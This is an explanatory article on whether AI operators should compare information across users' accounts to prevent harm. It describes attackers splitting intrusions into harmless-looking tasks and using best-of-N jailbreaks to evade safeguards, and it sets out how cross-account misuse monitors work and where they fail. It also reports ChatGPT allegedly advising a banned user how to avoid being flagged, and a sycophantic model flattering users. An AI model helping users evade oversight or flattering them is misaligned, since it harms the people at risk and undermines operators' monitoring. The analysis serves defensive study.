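# Should an AI system ever connect information across separate users to prevent harm?

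## What keeps users separate in an AI service, and who can connect them?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Hundreds of millions of people use these services. They ask about homework and computer code, but they also discuss illnesses, family quarrels, legal troubles and, very occasionally, plans to hurt someone.

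Each user talks to the assistant separately, and what one user tells it is not available in another user's conversation. Most users probably never think about this rule, which is called conversation isolation. It makes some dangers harder to notice because they show few signs in any one account. For example, a single question about a chemical is little reason for concern, but there may be good reason for concern if five accounts each ask about one step of the same synthesis. Whether anyone should compare those accounts depends on who would do it and exactly what they would compare.

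### The path of a message

When a user sends a message, the service assembles a block of text called the context. It contains the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the service and keeps its records), the conversation so far, the new message, and sometimes a file or search results. The model computes its reply from the context and from its weights, the numerical settings that training fixed before the conversation began. Another user's words are not in the context, so the model cannot take them into account or repeat them, however cleverly someone asks.

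Many assistants have a memory that adds material from the same person's earlier chats to the context. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes one that uses saved chats to personalise replies and that the user can switch off. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrower one for dangerous situations. A model with special safety training writes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier worrying exchanges. The service keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Someone who hints at violence on Monday may then get a more careful answer to an innocent-looking question on Thursday.

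In its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI found that performance on such split cases improved by 52% when the danger was to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many cases the model still misses. The summaries scored a decent 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but a mistaken note could still carry over into a user's later chats. Both features draw only on a single user's history.

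The operator, unlike the model, receives every user's messages. Unless it has agreed otherwise with a customer, it stores them, and it runs classifiers over them, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" or "possible fraud". Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble who compared the policies and interfaces of five chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), distinguishes privacy that rests on promises from privacy that rests on constraints. Isolation is a constraint for the model, which doesn't receive other users' text, but mostly a promise for the operator. The text is in the company's own systems, and policy, law and access controls determine what its staff and software may do with it.

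Training on users' chats could slightly weaken the separation between users. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a comparison of six large American developers, all of which used customers' chats to train their models by default. A later model could in principle retain traces of what many strangers wrote, and Christakis wants companies to publish their safeguards against "regurgitation", the reappearance of training text in someone else's answer. But training is slow and diffuse, so nobody could rely on it to reveal a plot in time, and it is of little use for preventing harm.

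### Who could make the connection

Three actors could connect information across users, and they differ in what they can reach and in whom they might tell.

The model in a conversation is the least able to connect users, because it can't use other users' words unless someone puts them into its context. It also replies immediately to a member of the public, so it may reveal anything it is given.

The operator's automated monitoring runs on the company's side of the service, where users can't see it. The simplest kind assesses each exchange separately. A cross-account monitor assesses a request partly based on requests from other accounts. Researchers call it a "stateful monitor" because it keeps a running record across requests. It may output only a score or an alert, which no other user receives.

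Human investigators can read whole conversations, form theories about who is behind them and bring in evidence from outside the service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company's threat intelligence team found several clusters of criminals whom it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it unless the victims pay. The affiliates seemed unconnected because each had their own tools and working habits, but the team concluded from their methods and aims that they were all part of one operation. Employees, rather than a model in the middle of a chat, made this connection using records of several operators' activity.

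Such employees are few relative to the traffic. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Software must have made or prepared nearly all of those decisions. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, a little over one in ten of those appealed. Only about 3.5% of the banned accounts appealed, so this fraction should not be read as the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. The total also includes bans for breaking rules on where the service is available, so it is a better measure of how widely the company enforces its rules than of how much danger users pose.

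### What they could connect

"Connecting information across users" covers at least four different operations.

| Connection | Example | Does anyone need to know whose accounts they are? |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts of one person | A man loses his account for planning an attack and opens another with a new email address. | Yes, that is the purpose |
| Similar requests from many accounts | Forty new accounts send nearly the same prompt within an hour. | No, though the likeness may suggest a common owner |
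| Statements by different people about the same person or event | A woman writes that her former partner frightens her; his cousin writes that he has bought a gun. | Not the writers' names, but someone must work out that both mean the same man |
| Counts over a whole population | Questions about one counterfeit pill triple in a week. | No |

The example of the former partner differs from the others because it singles out a man who may never have used the service, based on what other people said about him in conversations they thought were private.

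The table covers two separate acts. One of them, account linking, means concluding that two or more accounts belong to the same person or group. A provider can do this from payment details, devices or network addresses, without anyone reading a conversation. Google lists device identifiers and IP addresses among the data it collects from Gemini users. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of July 2026, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas sets beside the older text, adds images of identity documents and "facial geometry templates" for users who agree to verify their age or identity. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the checks as a way to keep its services safe and secure. It does not mention linking accounts, but a passport is much better evidence of common ownership than an IP address that a whole household shares.

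Content comparison means comparing what people say in different accounts without first establishing who owns those accounts. It requires the text, or something derived from it, but not names.

Linking accounts and comparing what users wrote intrude on people differently, so an operator could sensibly do one and refuse to do the other. Linking can expose someone who keeps separate accounts for a good reason, such as a doctor who uses one for paperwork and another to talk about depression. If the link is wrong, the operator may punish a user's flatmate for something the user did. Comparison uses what people wrote in ways they may not have expected, and an operator could mistake a chemistry class with a shared assignment for a conspiracy.

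In practice, noticing similar methods often leads to a conclusion about who is using them. The ShinyHunters investigators began with similarities in method and ended with a conclusion about a group. An account also does not always correspond to a person. In the same set of cases, Anthropic found that an attacker had used a stolen API key, the credential that lets a customer's software call the model, for roughly three weeks. Everything the attacker did with the key appeared under its owner's identity, so a system that linked accounts by credentials alone would have blamed the owner.

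### Why services isolate conversations

The most obvious reason to keep users separate is confidentiality. The same assistant serves both spouses in a divorce, rival companies, and managers as well as the employees who have complaints about them.

Security is another reason to keep users' information separate. People who can question a model without limit can often extract what is in its context, including things its developer told it to withhold. The surest way to protect one user's secret from another is therefore to leave it out of the context.

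Trust is harder to assess. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality harms users, who censor themselves, avoid the most valuable uses, or disclose too much on false assumptions. Some of users' present trust does seem to rest on false assumptions. In a study by Julia Ive and colleagues that Christakis cites, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. Other users can't see a person's chats, but all five providers in Christakis's own comparison reserved the right to have people read them, and only Gemini's interface warned users about this.

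Finally, data protection law requires a reason for each use of personal information, and a reason that covers one use may not cover another. Google tells European users that it relies on its contract with them to answer their questions, on their consent to run Memory, and on "legitimate interests", its own and the public's, to detect fraud and abuse. All three reasons apply to the same typed sentence, each for a different use.

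These reasons do not apply equally to the three actors. A model that held other people's secrets could reveal them to anyone. A monitor that only raises an alert inside the company does not expose one user to another, so leaks between users are much less of a concern, although the stored archive could be stolen. The objections based on trust and data protection remain, and if anything they are stronger against the operator, because it holds so much more information.

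### What the operators say they do

OpenAI described its approach to violent users in April 2026, in *Our commitment to community safety*. OpenAI says some risks become clear only over time, from a pattern within a long conversation "or across conversations". Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of known bad material, flag possible problems. Trained reviewers then assess what was flagged, together with the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". If they find a serious violation, the company may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

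OpenAI describes linking accounts that belong to the same person and examining that person's record at length. It does not explain how it determines that two accounts have the same owner, and it does not describe comparing one person's chats with another's.

It comes closer to that in what it tells its business customers. Many of them have "zero data retention", which means the operator discards prompts and replies after processing them. Safety systems have had to judge each interaction alone under this arrangement. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI warned that bad actors may "coordinate across accounts" and previewed a remedy, Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related interactions.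 OpenAI learns the category and severity of any alert, but its staff do not see the text. The announcement omits the crucial detail of what makes interactions "related". They might belong to one task, one customer or several customers.

Anthropic is the most direct of the three about why it wants to compare requests. Since June 2026 it has by default kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention before. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Viewed alone, each variation is just another request for the model to refuse, and the attack, like an espionage or extortion campaign, shows up only across many requests. By default no employee can read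 the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it when, for instance, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept, and in September 2026 Anthropic offered them an alternative. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company needs to keep data "so that it can be correlated across time and accounts", but the new scheme lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff can read the logs. The announcement does not specify whether "accounts" means the many accounts inside one bank or accounts at different firms. If each firm keeps its own logs under its own keys, a campaign that spreads its activity thinly across several firms might go undetected.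 Anthropic also let eligible customers run Fable 5 and 5.1, two of the models in question, with no retention until the scheme was ready. Presumably it judged the risk from those customers tolerable for a few months, though that is slightly at odds with its argument that effective detection requires storage.

Ordinary consumers have no such choice. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that the company removes deleted conversations from its storage systems within 30 days. But if an automated system has flagged a chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A score can therefore remain for five years after the text is gone, when nobody could check whether it was fair.

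Google's description is the vaguest. It lists purposes and legal grounds for fraud and abuse detection but does not explain whether its systems compare one user's chats with another's. Even when a user turns off the setting that saves activity, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and uses them to "protect Google, our users, and the public", with help from human reviewers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years and disconnects chats from the user's account before outside contractors receive them. Disconnecting the chats makes it harder for contractors to link accounts, but it would not prevent them from comparing the text.

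Between them, the companies acknowledge linking a banned user's accounts and looking for coordinated misuse across many accounts. Counting across users is uncontroversial enough that Anthropic's privacy policy, in the version that ConductAtlas reproduces, provides for publishing aggregated findings about how people use its services. None of these descriptions mentions matching what different people say about the same person or event. The companies may not do this, or they may do it without saying so, and users have no way to find out which.

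## What dangers show up only when several accounts are compared?

OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return under a new account failed in the months before a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. She had used two ChatGPT accounts, and it is hard to tell whether connecting them would have saved anyone.

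### Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to the letter, an automated system detected one of the accounts in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether its owner had broken the usage policy and whether to report the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

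According to Mother Jones (2026), a group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and the company's leaders then decided against it. Edelson (2026), a law firm acting for victims, describes court complaints alleging that the safety team had judged the threat credible and specific and that the leadership overruled the team.

Van Rootselaar opened another account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary did not explain how the company found it. Presumably something in its records, such as a name or a payment detail, tied the account to her. If the banned account carried the same detail, software could have matched the accounts months earlier. If it did not, OpenAI may have found the new account only because it knew whom to look for. An email address would have been little help because,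 according to a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted in Digital Journal, OpenAI itself tells users they can open a new account immediately with a different one.

O’Leary promised several changes. OpenAI would:

- keep strengthening its rules on referral, which it had already loosened to allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat;
- set up a direct point of contact with the Canadian police;
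- direct users in distress to help in their own area;
- improve its detection of people who return after a ban, giving priority to the most dangerous, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

Only the last of these involves connecting accounts. O'Leary also wrote that under the newer rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town that spring for not alerting the police to that account.

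The letter contains nothing about what Van Rootselaar wrote in the second account, so nobody could conclude from it alone that linking the accounts would have prevented the attack. She might have used the second account for homework, and then finding it would have led to another ban and probably nothing more.

In September the journalist Mark Follman published an article in Mother Jones based on what he said were large parts of both accounts. According to the summary in Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), Van Rootselaar used the new account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the old one, and the chatbot explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about school shootings. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever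 flagged the second account and got no answer. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that Follman's article did not disclose its sources.

OpenAI fought to keep the chat logs sealed, but on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of them released (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Five days later, *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) reported that they include advice ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar on the day she attacked the school. The second account was therefore not harmless, and OpenAI would have had something to act on if it had found the account in time.

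If the company had linked the accounts, it would have known that the owner of this one had already lost another over violence. A reviewer who knew that would have been less inclined to accept that a violent scenario was fiction. But if Follman is right, Van Rootselaar typed the same fact into the chat herself, so a monitor that examined only the new account could have detected it.

It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done with the link. In June 2025 its staff had argued over whether the first account was alarming enough to act on further, and the company only banned it. Under the same rules, it would most likely have banned the second account too, and Van Rootselaar had already got round one ban. Under the rules it adopted later, OpenAI would have reported the first account to the police about eight months before the shooting, without any linking. The referral threshold therefore probably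 mattered more than the missing link. Linking would have given OpenAI another chance, closer to the attack, to correct its original decision. Nobody can know what the police would have done with a warning at either time.

To make the link, OpenAI would not have needed to compare her words with anything another user had written.

### An attack divided into harmless-looking tasks

A case of espionage gives stronger evidence that comparing accounts reveals something new. Anthropic described it in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September, the company had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a version of its model that can run commands on a computer. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks,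 chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each intrusion.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the attackers hid its purpose. They told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm testing a client's defences. They also split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of the model. Each job looked acceptable by itself, because such firms routinely check servers for weaknesses and test whether passwords work.

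The attackers' own software collected the results of these jobs and determined what to do next. The attackers could therefore see the whole campaign, while each instance of Claude had only its own fragment and a false explanation of that fragment's purpose. Conversation isolation helped the attackers here because it kept the model from noticing what they were doing.

Anthropic could see more because it held the records of all the sessions. It says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. It then spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the organisations affected. Viewed in sequence, the jobs against one target showed someone surveying the network, breaking in, collecting passwords, and sorting the stolen files by value. The same sequence against many unrelated targets was harder still to explain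 as work for a client.

Strictly, this case is about separate sessions and only partly about separate accounts. Anthropic mentions multiple accounts but does not describe how the group divided its work among them. Some of the decisive evidence may have come from comparing sessions within a single account, which raises far fewer objections. But the technique would easily extend to many accounts, and a group with the resources of a state could open as many as it liked.

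A busy security firm might produce much the same record, since it would also run similar tests against dozens of organisations in quick succession, but with its clients' consent. Comparing accounts inside the service can't show whether a bank gave permission, so someone has to ask the bank. This is fairly easy for an operator, because it can check its suspicion with the supposed victim before accusing anyone, and the victim will usually be glad to be asked.

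The loss of privacy was also small. Claude was handling thousands of requests, often several a second, which is much faster than people send messages when they talk to a chatbot about a marriage or an illness. A system that looked for this pattern could ignore nearly all personal conversations.

Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which gave outsiders few technical details for checking its account, and this weakens the case a little. So does the fact that the comparison came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into. Ending the campaign early was still valuable, and a faster system would have made more mistakes because it would have had to act on less evidence.

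### Users A and B

Both of these cases involve one person or group behind several accounts. This section has to use an invented case to illustrate matching what different people say about the same person.

User A tells an assistant that her former partner, whom she names, has threatened her, saying she would be sorry she left. She wonders whether she is overreacting. Two days later the former partner, User B, uses his own account with the same service to ask what time the late shift ends at the clinic where she works and on which evenings a nearby gym holds the class she goes to. He mentions her name but doesn't make a threat, mention a weapon or express anger.

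The assistant can do a lot to help A based on her conversation. It can take her fear seriously, suggest that she keep a record of what he said, and tell her how to reach the police or a domestic violence service. But the operator has very little reason to act against B, because it has heard only one side of a quarrel, at second hand. Many people describe a former partner as threatening, and most of those partners will never attack anyone.

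B's questions are a little odd but have innocent explanations. He may need to hand over their child after work, or return her belongings at a time when she is out. A court may have ordered him to stay away from her, and he can't obey without some idea of where she will be.

The two conversations together reveal a danger that neither reveals alone. The man who A says threatened her is finding out where she will be and when. A doesn't know this, so she couldn't tell the police, and a friend who read her messages wouldn't learn it either. The operator's records may be the only place that contains both conversations. In this respect, the case for comparing accounts is stronger than at Tumbler Ridge, where reviewers had enough in one account to start an argument about calling the police.

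Still, an assistant can deal with part of the danger without comparing accounts. It can decline to help anyone work out a private individual's movements, whether or not it has heard of a threat. That would deny B one source of help, but it would not warn A, and B could still telephone the clinic. Comparing accounts therefore mainly adds the possibility of a warning.

To get that warning, the operator's software would have to recognise that the man A named owns B's account. Nobody can know in advance which two conversations belong together, so the software would have to extract and store the names of people mentioned in everyone's chats, including people who have never agreed to the service's terms. It could easily make mistakes, because many names are common and people often refer to a former partner by a first name or a nickname. A million conversations form about 500 billion possible pairs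 (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* conversations), so even if the software wrongly matched only one pair in a billion, it would produce about 500 false matches.

A correct match could also mislead, because A's story may be untrue. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan to murder him. An operator would have to expect cases like the one alleged. In such a case, a system that treated the woman's description of her husband as fact would direct suspicion at the person in danger. If he then asked about her movements because he was afraid of her, his questions would seem to confirm that suspicion.

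Suppose, however, that the match is correct and A is telling the truth. The assistant could warn her, which would reveal what B had asked in private. The operator could have an employee read both conversations, contact the police, or quietly make the assistant more careful with B. These responses affect A and B differently, and justifying the comparison does not justify all of them.

### Patterns in a whole population

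Comparing accounts can reveal dangers that involve no attacker, without anyone being under suspicion. Suppose that in an ordinary week 40 people tell an assistant that their heart is racing after they took a certain brand of diet pill, and one week 120 people do. Each of them might reasonably blame coffee or nerves. But if the conversations are independent of one another, the usual variation from week to week is about the square root of 40, or a little over six. A rise of 80 is nearly thirteen times that, which is far too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

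Extra reports of a symptom can have causes other than chance or a bad batch. A popular video about the pill could easily prompt 80 more people to mention a symptom they would otherwise have ignored, or a competitor with 80 accounts could invent the symptom. To guard against invented reports, the operator would have to check whether the accounts have a common owner. Even a simple count may therefore require some account linking, though it doesn't require anyone's name.

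Comparing accounts adds a great deal here because even a doctor reading carefully could not detect the danger from a single conversation, and the users cannot find one another. A mistake also does less harm than in the case of A and B. The operator can pass the figures to a medicines regulator, which can test the pills before it warns the public. A false alarm may hurt the manufacturer, but no user risks a visit from the police.

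The assistant itself may also be the dangerous product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its pre-release tests, including a trial with a small number of users, had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A flattered user has little reason to complain, and one flattering reply doesn't prove that the model has a general fault. The fault is much easier to recognise across thousands of replies to different people.

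An operator is well placed to look for faults like this because it can search its own model's replies, and users have a weaker claim to privacy over those replies than over their own messages. But the two are hard to separate, since a reply often repeats what the user confided.

The advice that ChatGPT reportedly gave Van Rootselaar about avoiding another flag was a fault of this kind. If it gave her that advice, it may well have given it to others, and OpenAI could have searched for similar replies without suspecting any particular user. If Follman's report is right, following up those replies would have led to individual accounts, including hers.

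## How well does monitoring across accounts catch coordinated misuse?

Anthropic's investigators spent about ten days working out the extent of the espionage campaign. An automated monitor has to decide while a user waits for a reply, without advance information about which of the service's many conversations are connected.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to catch coordinated misuse across accounts and tested it on simulated traffic. A partly overlapping team had built an earlier monitor that also searched many users' inputs for clusters of harmful ones, but *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reported that misuse split into parts could still often get past it. The newer monitor is designed for live traffic and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by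 running commands and using other software.

### How the monitor works

The monitor handles each new request in five steps.

First, a language model reads only the current conversation and gives it a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. Operators already use monitors like this. If the score is very high, the service can refuse the request immediately. The later steps are mainly for conversations with scores in the middle, which are slightly odd but not suspicious enough to justify a refusal.

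Second, another neural network turns the conversation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the text is about. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so two requests for help with a broken login page will have similar embeddings even if they use different words.

Third, the monitor assigns the conversation to a cluster, a group of earlier conversations with similar embeddings. Each cluster has a centroid, which is roughly the average of its members' embeddings. If *e* is the new embedding and *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ are the centroids of the *m* existing clusters, the monitor chooses cluster

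*J* = arg maxⱼ ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩, where *j* runs from 1 to *m*.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions in the two lists and adds up the results. The inner product is large when the lists are alike, and "arg max" means the cluster for which it is largest. If even the largest value is below a threshold τ, the conversation is unlike anything the monitor has stored, so it starts a new cluster. Otherwise the conversation joins cluster *J*, and the cluster's centroid shifts slightly towards it.

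Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the new conversation's embedding was (0.8, 0.6), and the two existing clusters had centroids (1, 0) and (0, 1). The embedding's inner products with the centroids would be 0.8 and 0.6. With τ at 0.7 the conversation would join the first cluster, and with τ at 0.9 it would start its own. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

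Fourth, the monitor keeps the cluster's most suspicious conversations, removes duplicates, and adds up the *k* highest suspicion scores. It sends the cluster for review when this sum passes one threshold and at least *k* conversations each pass another. For example, suppose *k* is 4, the sum must exceed 1.5, and at least four scores must each exceed 0.3. Four conversations that each score 0.4 add up to 1.6, so the monitor would send the cluster for review, although each conversation is only a weak risk signal. Brown and colleagues set the real thresholds using data they did not use in the test.

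Finally, a language model reads the new conversation together with the most suspicious excerpts from related ones, and decides whether the service should answer or refuse. It also does this when the new conversation itself scores fairly high. Under its instructions, similar offensive steps in separate sessions count as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session. The instructions also include a warning that the test's rules are deliberately strict and may block legitimate defensive security work.

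This approach compares content without linking accounts. Each excerpt has a session label that lets the model distinguish between conversations, but the monitor doesn't need information about who owns the accounts. It can group forty strangers working on similar problems as easily as one person's forty accounts.

Monitoring across accounts requires the operator to store different users' conversations and use software to compare them, although each user sees only an answer or a refusal.

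### How much more it catches

Brown and colleagues tested monitoring on security exercises, which they counted as misuse for the test without arguing that real services should refuse them. Many were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which competitors break into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. One AI model divided each exercise among several agents, each of which saw only its own part. An ordinary monitor caught the divided exercises only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

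The team then mixed the agents' conversations into records of harmless work by coding and web-browsing agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the higher ratio, 272 harmful conversations would be hidden among 27,200 harmless ones. The team used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations.

For comparison, a second monitor judged each conversation alone. Both monitors used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so a better model can't explain the difference between them.

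| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100, strict setting | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, strict setting | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser setting | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, looser setting | Single conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |

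Comparing accounts brought useful but limited gains. At the strict setting, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the monitor that compared accounts caught about 11 more of every 100 campaigns than the one that didn't, without refusing any more harmless users, but it still missed about 34. At the looser setting, the two monitors caught the same share of campaigns, but the one that compared accounts refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

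The definition of "caught" is also loose. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker already has the answers to the others. How much the refusal protects a victim depends on how early it comes.

The cross-account monitor had a shorter time to detection than the single-conversation monitor, though it was still rather slow. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one and the looser setting, it took 25.4 harmful steps, about a third fewer than the single-conversation monitor's 37.2. The single-conversation monitor caught 68.3% of campaigns in that comparison. Some of the reduction comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching them sooner, because the team scored each missed campaign as if detection had taken the campaign's whole length.

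Timing is a weakness of misuse monitors in general. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, each a single conversation. The set-ups that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Given a random harmful transcript with a divided task and a random harmless one, they ranked the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But all 17 did poorly when Pramod and colleagues gave credit only for a first alert between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of its goal. Stolen data can't be recalled, so a correct alert after the goal is complete mostly helps investigators.

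Speed was less of a problem for ordinary users. Response times hardly changed for about 99% of requests, because only a small fraction went to the model that reads across accounts. Clusters make this possible by reducing the number of comparisons. If a service has a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, the monitor compares a new request with 5,000 centroids instead of a million conversations. Regrouping all the conversations for each new request would be far slower still, since the work grows with the square of their number.

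### What two months of attacks on the monitor revealed

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally couldn't.

The team found that related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, so the final version draws evidence from several related clusters. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in the clusters' memory too long and caused false alarms, so the team changed how the monitor removes duplicates and ranks what remains.

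Brown and colleagues were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules in a single conversation. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variations of the same text, even after changing accounts. The monitor flagged these users more often as related activity built up across sessions, but longer conversations made little difference beyond the first few thousand words.

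This suggests that an operator might get much of the value of comparing accounts from catching repetition. People who are experimenting or in a hurry often repeat themselves, and acting on repetition is fairly safe because harmless users seldom send dozens of variations of one forbidden request. A patient group that avoids repeating itself is harder to catch. Brown and colleagues accept that someone who works hard enough at hiding a task can still complete part of it.

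### The people it wrongly refuses

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the service would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 out of a million harmless conversations. Some of these refusals would happen because of what strangers had asked. A student's question about network scanning might score 0.4, which is harmless enough by itself, but the service might refuse it because three other people had already asked something similar that week.

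The single-conversation monitor would also refuse 14,700 people at that setting, so comparing accounts changes who is refused and why, but not how many. People refused because of their own words can at least rephrase or explain their question, but those whose question fell into a suspicious cluster don't know what went wrong. The operator can't fully explain it to them without describing other people's conversations, and an employee would have to read those conversations to handle a complaint properly.

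The share of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common misuse is. In the test it was about 1%, so a million harmless conversations would come with about 10,000 harmful ones. Even if the monitor refused every harmful conversation, it would also refuse 14,700 harmless ones, so about 60% of its refusals would be mistaken. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, the same million would come with about 10 harmful ones, and nearly all of the refusals would be mistaken.

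The false positive rate might change in that case. Fewer attacks would make the clusters look less suspicious, which could lower the rate. But a much larger service would have many more security professionals asking alarming questions for good reasons, and their questions would fill the same clusters. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrows as the harmless background grows very large, but two ratios are not enough to predict the result at one in 100,000.

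The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. The harmless traffic in the test was mostly ordinary software and web work. With a monitor for cyberattacks, people who discuss recipes or homework would probably almost never be refused, but people who test networks for a living might be refused constantly.

A wrong refusal is usually only an annoyance, and a monitor with this error rate may be good enough to pause an agent running commands on somebody's server. It isn't nearly good enough to ban people automatically, let alone report them to the police.

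### Other ways to catch the same misuse

Instead of comparing accounts, an operator could try to improve the monitor that reads one conversation at a time. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless agent records, the program caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a language model to read the text. The program slowed the service by 0.6%.

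These figures aren't directly comparable with Brown and colleagues' results because the tests and definitions of harm differ, but they do suggest that GPT-4.1 mini was a weak baseline. A better monitor might recognise, from a single conversation, some of the campaigns that seemed to require comparison across accounts. But better scores would also improve the clusters, so comparing accounts might still have an advantage. And if a request is harmless by itself, no monitor can tell from that request alone what the user plans to do with the answer.

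Another option is to combine sessions only within each account. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a checklist for each user ID. Experts first break a harmful project, such as a fake login page for stealing passwords, into the components it requires. The detector reads the assistant's replies and marks which components the user has obtained in any session. It raises an alert when the user has enough of them.

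In a test with 336 scenarios, a detector that monitored across accounts caught 75.0% of the harmful cases, while one that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of the first detector's alerts and 96% of the second's were correct. But the test had a balance of harmful and harmless cases, so a much smaller share of alerts would be correct in real traffic, where misuse is rare.

The checklist benefits users because they can dispute an alert such as "this account has obtained four of the five components", a reviewer can check it, and nobody comes under suspicion because of a stranger. Its two main limits are that it can recognise only projects that experts have listed in advance, and that Isak and Dressman assume each person uses only one account. They suggest that a real service would also need evidence that is harder to spread across accounts, such as payment details or device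 information. Using such evidence would turn the checklist into a form of account linking.

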